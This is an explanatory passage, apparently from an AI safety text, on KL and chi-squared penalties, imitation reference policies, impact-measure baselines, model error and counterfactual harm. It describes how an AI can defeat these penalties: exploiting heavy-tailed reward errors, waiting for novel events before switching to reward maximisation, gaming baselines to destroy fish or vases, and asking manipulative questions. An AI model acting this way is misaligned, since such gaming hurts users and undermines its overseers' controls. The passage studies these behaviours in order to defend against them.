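A KL penalty limits how often the AI can do things that the reference policy rarely does, but if the reward for an exploit is large enough, the AI needs to use it only occasionally. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that this can defeat the penalty completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

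For example, suppose the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. The AI could raise its average reward by about 10 by getting a reward of 1,000 in 1% of cases, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.15. It could get the same increase from a reward of a million once in 100,000 cases, with a divergence of only 0.0003. It can make the divergence arbitrarily small by aiming for ever more extreme rewards. If the tail were light, with probability e⁻ᵗ instead, both plans would have a divergence of about 10.

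In the heavy-tailed case, the AI acts almost exactly like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its answers are no more useful on average. The formula for π* doesn't help, because Z is infinite for every β. But Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

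They then examined two openly available reward models. The rewards for 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot looked light-tailed, and the results for random token strings were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring for those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

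Light tails may not be enough in practice. Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that training hard on a learned reward eventually made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward are related to true quality, which would break the assumption behind their positive result. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

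Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can distort the task. If a trading AI's rewards and losses are capped, it is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one that already reaches the cap. A quantiliser keeps its bound on harm even with heavy tails, but may stop being useful. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting only outcomes above a very high reward threshold, much as a quantiliser with a tiny q does, mostly selects for large errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, the average quality of the selected outcomes falls back to that of the reference policy.

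### Similar actions with different consequences

Small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose the reference policy for an insulin pump chooses the lower of two doses half the time, and the AI chooses it 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 per decision. Over 100 decisions, the AI gives about 60 low doses, while the reference policy would give 60 or more about 3% of the time. The patient's blood sugar could then stay for long periods at levels that are rare under the reference policy.

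Conversely, a policy can choose very different actions that have the same result, such as wording an email differently. A penalty on action probabilities also applies to these harmless differences.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the situations that the policies lead to. Their occupancy measure, μπ(s, a), is the share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with earlier steps counting for more. They measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence:

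χ² = Σ μπ(s, a)² / μπ₀(s, a) − 1

The chi-squared divergence penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For a policy that always gave the chatbot's exploit, the chi-squared divergence would be 999 and the KL divergence 6.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on true performance. Let r here be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one in the situations that the reference policy visits. If both improvements are in standard deviations,

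true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (improvement in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Suppose a flawed reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and rises by 2. If the chi-squared divergence is 9, the true reward rises by at least 0.25. If the divergence is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost all penalties on action probabilities cannot provide a bound like this in general.

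They tested both kinds of penalty on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards. AI-driven cars were rewarded for average traffic speed, and without a penalty they blocked the slip roads to keep the motorway clear. A pandemic planner's reward left out the political damage from its decisions. An insulin pump's reward favoured saving money on insulin, and a tomato-watering robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the true reward (in thousands for traffic and insulin), where higher is better.

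| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, but the usual KL penalty brought no real improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Comparing visited states worked better in all four tasks. The table uses the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer would struggle to find without seeing the true reward. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65 in the pandemic task, far better than any policy trained with a penalty.

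Comparing visited states takes more work than comparing action probabilities. The designer has to run both policies and train a second network to tell their states apart, and the penalty depends on that network's estimates. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same because the answer is its only action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools. An agent could phrase each command much as the reference model would and still leave a database in a state the reference model would never have produced.

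### When the reference policy is an imitation

A designer who trusts a human usually can't compare the AI with that human directly, and has to use a model trained to imitate them. Suppose the human would never give the chatbot's exploit, but the imitation gives it with probability 0.001. This is an excellent copy by the standards of imitation learning, with a KL divergence from the human of about 0.001. But at β = 1, the AI would still give the exploit 94% of the time. Its divergence would be moderate from the imitation but infinite from the human.

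Cohen and colleagues argue that better training doesn't reliably remove this gap. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible explanation of the human's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. When an event is unlike anything in the training data, the imitator must assign some probability to the human following the rule "behave normally until this event, then do whatever maximises reward", because that rule has a short description and fits all the data so far. An AI that maximises reward can wait for such an event and then follow the rule. The KL divergence depends mainly on the length of the rule's description, however long the AI follows it. More training data makes simple new events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

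No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so they looked for the same pattern in an experiment. An AI wrote a teacher's side of a conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's side and also served as the reference policy. The AI received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

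With a budget of 20, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because after several blank turns Mixtral itself is likely to produce more. With a budget of 10, the AI was silent only part of the time. A chatbot judging the transcripts preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the AI in 89% of comparisons at the larger budget and 85% at the smaller one.

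The experiment shows why a low average divergence per token can be misleading. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the AI was silent for at least as large a share of the time, even though its divergence per token had fallen. Silence is a mild failure, however, and the experiment doesn't show that a more capable AI would fail catastrophically.

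Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, suppose three models assign these probabilities:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Good | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Exploit | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |

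The lowest values add up to 0.958, so the imitator asks the human for help with the remaining probability of 0.042. If one of the models is accurate, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. An AI that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the human, and it can't take an action that the human would never take. Requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman AI achieves.

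### Starting from a safe policy and moving away from it

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a scheme in which the permitted distance grows with the AI's knowledge. The AI starts by following a baseline policy that is safe for the time being, such as doing nothing or imitating a human. It departs from this policy only when it has learned enough to know that doing so is safe. A fixed β or q, by contrast, allows as much deviation on the AI's first day as after years of experience.

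The AI can't find out which departures are dangerous by trying them, so it also asks the user questions, including some about the user's values. A powerful AI might ask a question that manipulates the user. Kosoy therefore has the AI quantilise over questions, assuming that a useful question takes much less searching to find than a manipulative one. If one question in a hundred is useful and one in a billion is manipulative, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can ask useful questions with at most a one in ten million chance of manipulation. As the AI learns more about how manipulation works, it can avoid such questions more reliably. Before any irreversible step, it has to ask the user for a firm answer.

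The baseline only has to be safe for long enough for the AI to learn. This suits a world that is stable in the short term but dangerous in the long term, where an AI that never left the baseline would also be a risk. It doesn't suit the AI that takes over a moving car, if the baseline is to do nothing. The scheme also needs a precise language in which the AI can ask questions and give explanations that an ordinary user can understand and check. Kosoy presented it as a preliminary design. The hardest part may be the test for whether the AI knows enough to leave the baseline, since an overconfident AI would leave too early.

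## How accurately must the AI model the alternative?

How much an AI has to know about its alternative depends on which alternative the designer chose. With a starting-state baseline, the AI needs only a record of how things were at the start, while with an inaction baseline it has to estimate how the world would have changed if it had done nothing.

| Alternative | What the AI has to know about it | How far it has to forecast | How anyone could check it |
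|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | how the world was when the AI began | not at all | look at the record |
| Stepwise inaction, next state only | what one no-op would lead to from here | one step | do nothing occasionally and watch |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | what continued inaction would lead to from here | the length of the rollout | stop for that long in similar situations |
| Inaction | everything that would have happened since the AI began | the AI's whole running time | no direct check |
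| Reference policy, compared by actions | how likely the policy is to take each action | not at all | record what the policy does |
| Reference policy, compared by visited states | which situations the policy would lead to | a whole run of the policy | run the policy |

Lindner and colleagues point out that rollouts require a simulator or a model of the environment. Simulating inaction requires only part of such a model, because the AI only has to predict what happens if it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the AI's actual policy after each action, which requires a model of everything that policy might do.

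The last column matters because a model can fit every observation and still be wrong about the alternative. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. An AI's model predicts that every available action earns nothing, so the AI keeps taking the first action. That action really does earn nothing, so each result confirms the model. Another action would have succeeded every time, but the AI will never find this out if it only repeats the first action. Similarly, an AI that is always active never sees what its no-op leads to.

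### Errors that cancel

Suppose an AI manages irrigation for the farms around a lake, and its impact measure tracks the weight of fish in the water. It forecasts the fish under its plan and under the alternative. Each forecast has an error with a standard deviation σ of 10 tonnes, which is roughly the typical size of the error. The error in the difference between the forecasts then has a standard deviation of

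√(2σ²(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is about 14.1 tonnes, so the comparison is less accurate than either forecast. But both forecasts depend on the same rain. If the model expects too much rain, it overestimates the fish in both cases, and most of the mistake disappears in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation falls to about 3.2 tonnes.

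The correlation is probably highest for plans that change very little, because the two forecasts then describe almost the same lake. A plan to drain half the lake has much less in common with the alternative. Comparison is therefore most accurate for small impacts, where Naiff and Goel think an impact measure most needs to be accurate.

Because a distance can't be negative, the remaining errors make a harmless plan appear to have some impact, whichever direction they go in. If the errors follow a bell curve, this apparent impact averages about 2.5 tonnes with the correlated errors and 11.3 tonnes with the independent ones. Doing nothing scores zero under an inaction default, since the AI would make the same forecast twice. A poor model can therefore bias the AI towards inaction even when its errors are too high as often as they are too low.

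New information can also stop the errors from cancelling. If the AI counts the fish exactly at the end of the year but leaves its old forecast of the alternative unchanged, the error in the difference rises from 3.2 tonnes to 10, even though it now knows more than before. Correcting the forecast for the rain that actually fell brings the error back down to about 3.1. This correction matters most for the inaction baseline, where the AI keeps comparing an observed world with a forecast it made long ago. It also raises the question of which chance events the two worlds should share.

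### Which errors matter

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it gets a particular comparison right. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, but the model predicts 51% for the second. This error of two percentage points is enough to make it rank the actions in the wrong order. In another example, the model gets one feature of every outcome wrong, but still estimates every policy's value exactly because the feature doesn't affect the reward. The error could distort an impact measure that tracked that feature.

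Errors also build up over time. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and the AI knows the rewards exactly, but its probabilities for the next state can be off by up to p. Zhu and colleagues show that the forecast of a plan's total score over H steps can be off by up to

p · H(H − 1)/2

If p is 1%, this limit is 0.06 points over 4 steps, 0.66 over 12 steps, and 49.5 over 100 steps, out of a possible 100. It grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, H, because an early mistake can affect every later step. A stepwise default with short rollouts keeps H small, but under the inaction default H grows for as long as the AI runs.

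### Searching for the best-looking plan

An AI usually compares many plans, and the one that looks best is likely to be one it has overestimated. Suppose it considers 100 equally good plans, and the errors in its comparisons are independent, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On average, the best-looking plan will look about 8 points better than it is. With a million plans, the overestimate is about 15 points.

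Part of the error may come from the forecast of the alternative, which is the same for all 100 plans, so that part can't make one plan look better than another. If this shared error accounts for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the average overestimate falls from about 8 to 5.6.

Penalties have the same problem. If each of the 100 plans would kill 30 tonnes of fish, the one with the lowest estimate will appear to kill about 22. A more thorough search makes this underestimate larger unless the model also improves.

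Smith and Winkler described this bias in 2006 as the optimizer's curse, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). It is also common in work on human decisions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that proposed better decision rules. All but two estimated the benefits with a model of what would have happened under other decisions. Bastani and colleagues show that estimating benefits this way can yield large gains that aren't real, and that the usual justifications for it, even combined, don't rule this out.

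An AI that scores its plans with its own world model is in the same position. A second model could re-score the chosen plan, but this helps only to the extent that its errors are unrelated to the first model's, and two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

### Too bad or too good

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose the lake would hold 60 tonnes of fish without the AI. The table shows how the deviation for three outcomes depends on what the AI believes about the alternative. The first number in each cell includes only losses, and the second includes all changes.

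| Forecast for the lake without the AI | 40 tonnes remain | 60 tonnes remain | 90 tonnes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes (too bad) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 50 |
| 60 tonnes (correct) | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 30 |
| 90 tonnes (too good) | 50 / 50 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 0 |

Suppose 60 tonnes of fish would survive without the AI, but the AI predicts only 40. It can then kill a third of the fish without penalty. A plan that leaves 50 tonnes is scored as a gain of 10 tonnes, even though it causes a loss of 10. If the measure penalizes any difference from the predicted alternative, including increases, it even rewards the AI for reducing the stock to 40 tonnes.

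The effect of an overly optimistic forecast depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always has a deviation of zero because the AI compares it with itself. Irrigation that leaves the fish unharmed has a deviation of 30, so the AI may refuse a useful and harmless job. With the inaction baseline, the AI can count 60 tonnes of fish when it believes there should have been 90. Doing nothing then also has a deviation of 30, and the AI can reduce it only by adding fish, which would steer the lake towards a state it would never have reached without the AI.

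This qualifies Naiff and Goel's view that overestimating an impact is the safer mistake. Their view holds when the AI can respond by doing less, but not when it can lower its estimated impact by intervening more.

### Whether rough estimates are enough

Armstrong and Levinstein believe their measure, which is based on billions of variables, can work with a rough model. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely, because the AI only makes its best estimate of R. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values, and each new variable multiplies that number, so a dangerous plan should become much harder to find as variables are added.

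They even see an advantage in the AI's limits, since effects that it can't predict hardly raise R. An AI that deliberately took over, however, would do so because it predicted success, and that prediction would raise R. This is a good argument about deliberate plans, but it doesn't cover accidents that the AI fails to foresee. If its model contains no link between irrigation and fish, draining the lake won't change its forecast for the fish.

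Rough estimates also make small effects hard to detect. One version of the measure uses the largest difference in any one variable. If the AI tracks a million variables, and each estimated difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, a plan that changes nothing will score about 5 on average. A takeover that shifts thousands of variables by 100 would still stand out, but a side effect that shifts one variable by 2 would not. Rough estimates may therefore be enough to contain a powerful AI but not to prevent small side effects, such as a broken vase.

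### An alternative that depends on a rare event

Even a rough estimate of R needs the right alternative. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world where the AI's start signal fails to arrive. The signal passes along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They keep the chance tiny because the designers built the AI to be used, so it should be almost certain to start. In principle, it doesn't matter that the signal is so rarely blocked, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

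In practice, the AI has to model what else would probably be true if the signal failed. Suppose the gas blocks the signal once in a million attempts, and a citywide power cut would block it once in 100,000. If the signal failed, there would be a 91% chance of a power cut. The AI would then compare the real city with one that is probably dark, and count working street lights as a deviation. If the designer made the gas block the signal once in a thousand attempts, the chance of a power cut given a failed signal would fall to about 1%, but the AI would fail to start more often. The designer would also have to know about every other cause of failure that is nearly as likely.

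Armstrong and Levinstein also mention supposing that the signal failed while leaving its causes alone. This would remove the power cut, but they use ordinary conditional probabilities to keep the proposal simple.

People's reactions are also hard to model. If the AI didn't start, its designers would probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again, so the world "without the AI" might contain it a few minutes later. Armstrong and Levinstein point to separate proposals for making an AI disregard such attempts. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. The AI then has fewer reactions to predict, because people behave the same way whether it is on or off until its decisions have visible effects.

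### When a better model changes what counts as impact

A more accurate model doesn't always improve the comparison. In the example of the capricious voter whose breakfast decides an election, a rough model might give Alice a 50% chance of winning whether the AI serves apricots or biscuits. A near-perfect model would predict that she wins with apricots and loses with biscuits. Switching to the better model raises the breakfast's estimated impact from almost nothing to the maximum, even though its actual effect hasn't changed.

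Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI systems get better at prediction. In an environment where small disturbances have large effects, nearly every action leads to a very different world than inaction would. A penalty weight low enough to let the AI act may then be too low to prevent real side effects. They argue that the impact measure has to become more sophisticated along with the model. They don't recommend weakening the AI's predictions, because it needs them to avoid causing harm.

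Describing the world in less detail helps somewhat. For example, an AI that forecasts online sales does better predicting total demand than modeling every customer separately. But a small disturbance can still show up in coarse features such as the weather. A capable AI may also benefit from changing its features to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail.

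The AI's concept of impact may also shift when it revises its model of the world, even if nobody has tampered with that model. Naiff and Goel compare this to a believer who considers private blasphemy momentous but finds it trivial after losing their faith. An AI could similarly replace the concepts its designer used to define impact, and its new definition might no longer match what people mean by the word.

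At the lake, an early model might record only the total weight of fish. If carp replaced the native species, the weight could stay the same, and the measured deviation would be zero. A later model that distinguishes species would correctly count this as a large impact. But if a later model instead describes the lake in terms of energy and nutrients, "fish" must be translated into those terms, and a mistake in the translation could make the loss of every fish look minor.

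The case for rough estimates is weaker because the AI still has to recognise each variable after it revises its model, even if the variable is just the signal on a particular wire.

Naiff and Goel suggest teaching the AI about impact only after it has learned a world model. People would rate the impact of various outcomes, and a separate classifier would learn from the ratings without altering the world model, so the model's concepts wouldn't shift in meaning during that training. If the AI kept learning afterwards, its world model could still change until the classifier no longer fit it, so people might have to check or repeat the ratings. Naiff and Goel call for tests in simple simulated worlds where the AI sees only part of what is happening and has an imperfect model. The main gridworld experiments didn't test these conditions, because they used perfect models of what inaction would lead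 to.

### Choosing a plan when several models might be right

If an AI can't tell which of several models is correct, it can look for a plan that beats the alternative under all of them. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, developed this approach for organisations such as companies and hospitals that want to replace their current policy without risking a worse result. Let V(π, m) be the score of policy π if model m is correct, and let π₀ be the baseline policy. The method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain:

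max over π of min over m of [V(π, m) − V(π₀, m)]

The same model m appears in both terms, so the method always compares the two policies in the same possible world. This example has two models and two new plans.

| Policy | Score under model A | Score under model B | Worst score | Gain under A | Gain under B | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan x | 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
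| Plan y | 6 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 3 | −4 |

An AI that maximises its worst score picks plan y, which does 4 points worse than the baseline if model A is right, whereas an AI that maximises its worst gain over the baseline picks plan x, which beats the baseline by at least 1 point under either model. The baseline always has a gain of zero, so the second AI never has to pick a plan whose worst gain is negative. Its plan therefore does at least as well as the baseline if the true model is among the candidates.

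An older test compares the new plan's worst score with the baseline's best. Plan x fails because its worst score, 3, is less than the baseline's best, 10. Even the baseline would fail against itself, because its worst score is 2. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the best policy earns 11 or −9 and the baseline earns 10 or −10, depending on which model is right. The best policy is 1 point ahead in both cases, but the older test rejects that policy because it compares −9 with 10.

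Sometimes only a mixture of plans guarantees a gain. If one plan gains 1 point under model A and nothing under model B, and another does the reverse, neither guarantees a gain on its own. Choosing between them by coin toss gains half a point on average under either model.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes much easier if the baseline's results are known exactly. V(π₀, m) is then the same for every model, so it cancels out like any fixed alternative, leaving an ordinary worst-case problem.

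Their practical algorithm therefore assumes that the model makes no errors about the baseline's actions. They give two reasons. Organisations often collect their data while following the baseline, so they know its results best, and errors in the model often affect both policies alike. The first reason also applies when an AI is compared with inaction, at least early on, because all records from before its deployment describe a world without it. Those records become less useful as the AI changes the world.

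The shortcut can lose the benefit of comparing both policies under the same model. In the example above, the shortcut would replace the baseline's two possible scores with one assumed score. Unless plan x uses the same uncertain actions as the baseline, the algorithm would never choose plan x. It would keep the baseline if the assumed score were above 5 and choose plan y if that score were below 5.

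Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of customers using a website and on a battery that buys and sells energy. On the website task, trusting the model completely could give much worse results than the baseline when there was little data. The algorithm improved on the baseline by departing from it only where the model was reliable enough. The data for this task came from random actions instead of the baseline, so the algorithm did well even without the first of its two justifications. It also did best in most of the battery tests, though those results are averages over only five runs.

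*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for data in which a hidden factor may have affected both people's treatment and their results. The rule with the best worst-case gain keeps the baseline decision whenever the range of possible effects includes zero. If a drug might change a patient's score by anything from −2 to 5 points, the rule keeps the doctor's usual decision.

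In control engineering, *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) compares a controller with an ideal one that knows future disturbances. Letting the ideal controller vary with the model error gave better results than fixing it for one assumed model, especially when the error was large. The comparison used the measure the new controller was designed to minimise, so some advantage was to be expected.

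A worst-case gain protects against errors in the model but not against an incomplete score V, so the designer still has to include side effects in it, for example through an impact penalty.

### Requiring a margin for error

Zhu and colleagues turn the comparison into a test that an AI can apply to each proposed change. The AI accepts a plan only if

S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the predicted gain over a reference policy, B is a limit on the error from the world model, and ξ is a limit on the error from estimating S with a finite number of simulations. If the predicted gain is 8, B is 5 and ξ is 1, the margin is 2 and the AI accepts the plan. If B is 9, it keeps to the reference policy or gathers more evidence. A rejected plan may still be a good one. If the limits hold in every situation the AI might reach, applying the test at each step guarantees an expected total at least as high as the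 reference policy's.

In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the test reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% across 11,520 proposed changes. The data needed grew with the inverse square of the true advantage, so confirming an advantage half as large took about four times as much data. Reusing a single check of the model for 200 decisions took 664 real trials, instead of the 350,400 needed for separate checks.

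They also applied the rule to language models that call software tools. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on an average of 63.5% of tasks across three benchmarks. When it accepted every revision suggested by a learned world model, its success rate fell to 50.8%. With the test, its success rate rose to 91.6%. The benchmarks measured whether the model made the right tool call, so the results show the danger of trusting a world model too readily, but not whether the test prevents side effects.

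The designer can set B using past cases where the true difference between the plan and the reference policy is known. A simulator can supply such cases by running both. In the real world, an AI with the stepwise baseline could gather evidence by occasionally doing nothing where that is safe, but each trial shows only one of the two outcomes, so it would have to estimate the difference by averaging over similar situations. If an inaction baseline covers years of the AI's own influence, nobody can observe what would have happened without that influence, and the designer would have to justify B another way.

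## What counts as the alternative when outcomes are partly random?

When chance plays a part, even a perfect model of the world can leave the alternative undefined, because doing nothing could lead to many different worlds. The designer has to decide which of them to compare with the actual one. This choice matters in an example devised for the future-task method, where an AI is in a room with a vase and its default is to do nothing. In 10% of cases, a person walks in and knocks the vase over. The designer wants the AI to leave the person alone in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%.

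### Sharing the chance events

Suppose the deviation is 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. The AI could simulate the alternative with new, independent chance events. An idle AI would then differ from its own default 18% of the time, because the person breaks the vase only in the actual room in 9% of cases and only in the simulated room in another 9%.

Guarding the vase would lower this figure to 10%, because the actual vase would always be whole and would differ from the simulated one only when the person walks in during the simulation. Independent chance events therefore give the AI a reason to interfere.

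Comparing averages fixes that problem but creates another. By default, the person walks in and breaks the vase 10% of the time. An idle AI doesn't change that figure, so its deviation is zero. But an AI could also protect the vase whenever the person walks in and smash it in one ninth of the other cases, which is 10% of all cases. The average would stay the same even though the AI had changed the outcome in 20% of cases.

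Shared randomness means using the same chance events in the actual and alternative worlds, so that only the AI's action differs. If the person walks into the room in one world, they also walk into it in the other. The table compares the three methods.

| What the AI does | Independent chance events | Averages | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Always protects the vase | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
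| Protects it from the person, breaks it in one ninth of other cases | 0.18 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always breaks the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only shared randomness gives the idle AI zero penalty and penalizes everything else. It is easy to arrange in a simulation, where a program generates chance events from a starting number called the random seed. Running the program twice with the same seed produces the same events. However, an action that triggers one extra random draw can shift all the later ones, so the two runs stop matching. Giving each source of chance its own seed avoids this.

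The proof that no behaviour earns a larger future-task bonus than the default applies only to environments without randomness. Fixing the random seed would let the same reasoning apply to random environments, but the real world has no seed, and nobody has a clear method for doing the equivalent outside a simulation.

### Effects too chaotic to predict

Shared randomness also has a drawback in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones. In Armstrong and Levinstein's election example, the winner depends on whether an AI serves one capricious voter apricots or biscuits for breakfast. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning after either breakfast, and the two results are independent. Even with the same chance events in both worlds, the winner differs half the time. If biscuits are the default, serving apricots has a deviation of 0.5, and almost any other trivial action might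 have the same deviation.

Armstrong and Levinstein count only changes that the AI could predict beforehand, so the choice of breakfast has no impact, even if it happens to swing a very close election. They argue that many minor events could swing such an election, and that processes such as the weather can magnify any small difference. If every resulting change counted, no action would have a low impact.

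This is a sensible answer for the election, but it means comparing probabilities again, which can miss the AI that saves some vases and breaks others. The long list of variables partly solves this. If the list records whether the person walked in, the combination of a visitor and an unbroken vase has a probability of 10% with that AI and zero without it, so the measure R is 0.1 instead of zero.

The designer could also compare forecasts of what will happen with and without the action, using everything the AI knows at the moment it acts. Just before it smashes a vase in an empty room, the AI can predict that the vase would otherwise stay whole. When it serves breakfast, it can't predict how that will change the election. This comparison would therefore count the broken vase but not breakfast's effect on the election. It would also ignore any harm that depends on something nobody can see in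 advance, such as a patient's hidden allergy.

### Predicting a result and knowing what would have happened

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how likely patients are to survive with it and without it, which a randomised trial can estimate. If a treated patient dies, the family may ask whether that patient would have lived without the treatment. A trial may not answer this counterfactual question, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. More data reduces ordinary prediction error but may not help here.

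Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a structural causal model to answer such questions. The model lists the relevant variables and gives each one a function, which calculates its value from its causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything about the case that the model doesn't list, such as a patient's genes. Once the noise is known, nothing else is left to chance. Working out what would have happened then takes three steps:

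1. Use what actually happened to infer how likely each value of the noise is.
2. Change the action to the alternative and leave the noise as it was.
3. Calculate the new outcome.

The noise plays the same part as the random seed in a simulation, so the second step is a form of shared randomness.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments save 80% of patients, but the researchers say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it.

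The harm from Treatment 2 depends on who has the allergy. The table divides patients by what would happen to them with and without treatment.

| Treatment | Survive either way | Survive only if treated | Survive only if untreated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment 2, allergy only in patients who would die untreated | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment 2, allergy unrelated to the disease | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
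| Treatment 2, allergy only in patients who would recover untreated | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

In every row, 80% of patients survive with treatment and 50% without it. A trial that records only treatment and survival would therefore give the same results in all four cases, however many patients took part. From those results, we can conclude only that between 0% and 20% of all patients would die with Treatment 2 but live without it. Richens and colleagues get 10% by assuming that the allergy is unrelated to the disease.

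Researchers can narrow the range with further knowledge, such as a test that identifies allergic patients, or with assumptions. According to Richens and colleagues, the usual assumption in clinical trials is that a patient's outcome with treatment gives no information about their outcome without it. Under this assumption, Treatment 2 harms 20% × 50% = 10% of patients. But Treatment 1 also has a 20% death rate, so the same calculation gives 10% for both treatments and no longer distinguishes them.

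*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies a more promising case, in which software gives a human expert a set of possible answers. The software causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong while using it. Under certain assumptions, designers can estimate or bound the average harm from observational data, then look for settings that keep it below a chosen limit.

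### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the loss it causes compared with a default action in the same case:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action, x is the context, y is the actual outcome and a₀ is the default action. U is the value of the result to the person affected. P(y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to outcome y*, given what actually happened, and the sum is over all such outcomes. The benefit has the same formula with the two values of U swapped.

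The formula compares the two outcomes case by case before averaging, so a gain for one patient can't cancel out a loss for another. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's average gain over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an AI that maximises expected survival has no reason to prefer either.

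Their harm-averse AI instead maximises

V = U − λh

This has the same form as U = u − μR, with harm to people as the impact measure and λ as the penalty weight. Treatment 1 scores 0.8, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. The AI chooses Treatment 1 for any positive λ. If only Treatment 2 is available, the AI gives it if λ is below 3.

An investment example shows how this differs from avoiding risk. Alice expects a return of $100 on her investment, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80 she put in.

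An AI that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An AI that subtracts a penalty for variance never chooses the extra $10. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is weak and cancels it if the penalty is strong. The penalty includes variance caused by the market as well as variance the AI adds, so a strong penalty rules out even a guaranteed improvement.

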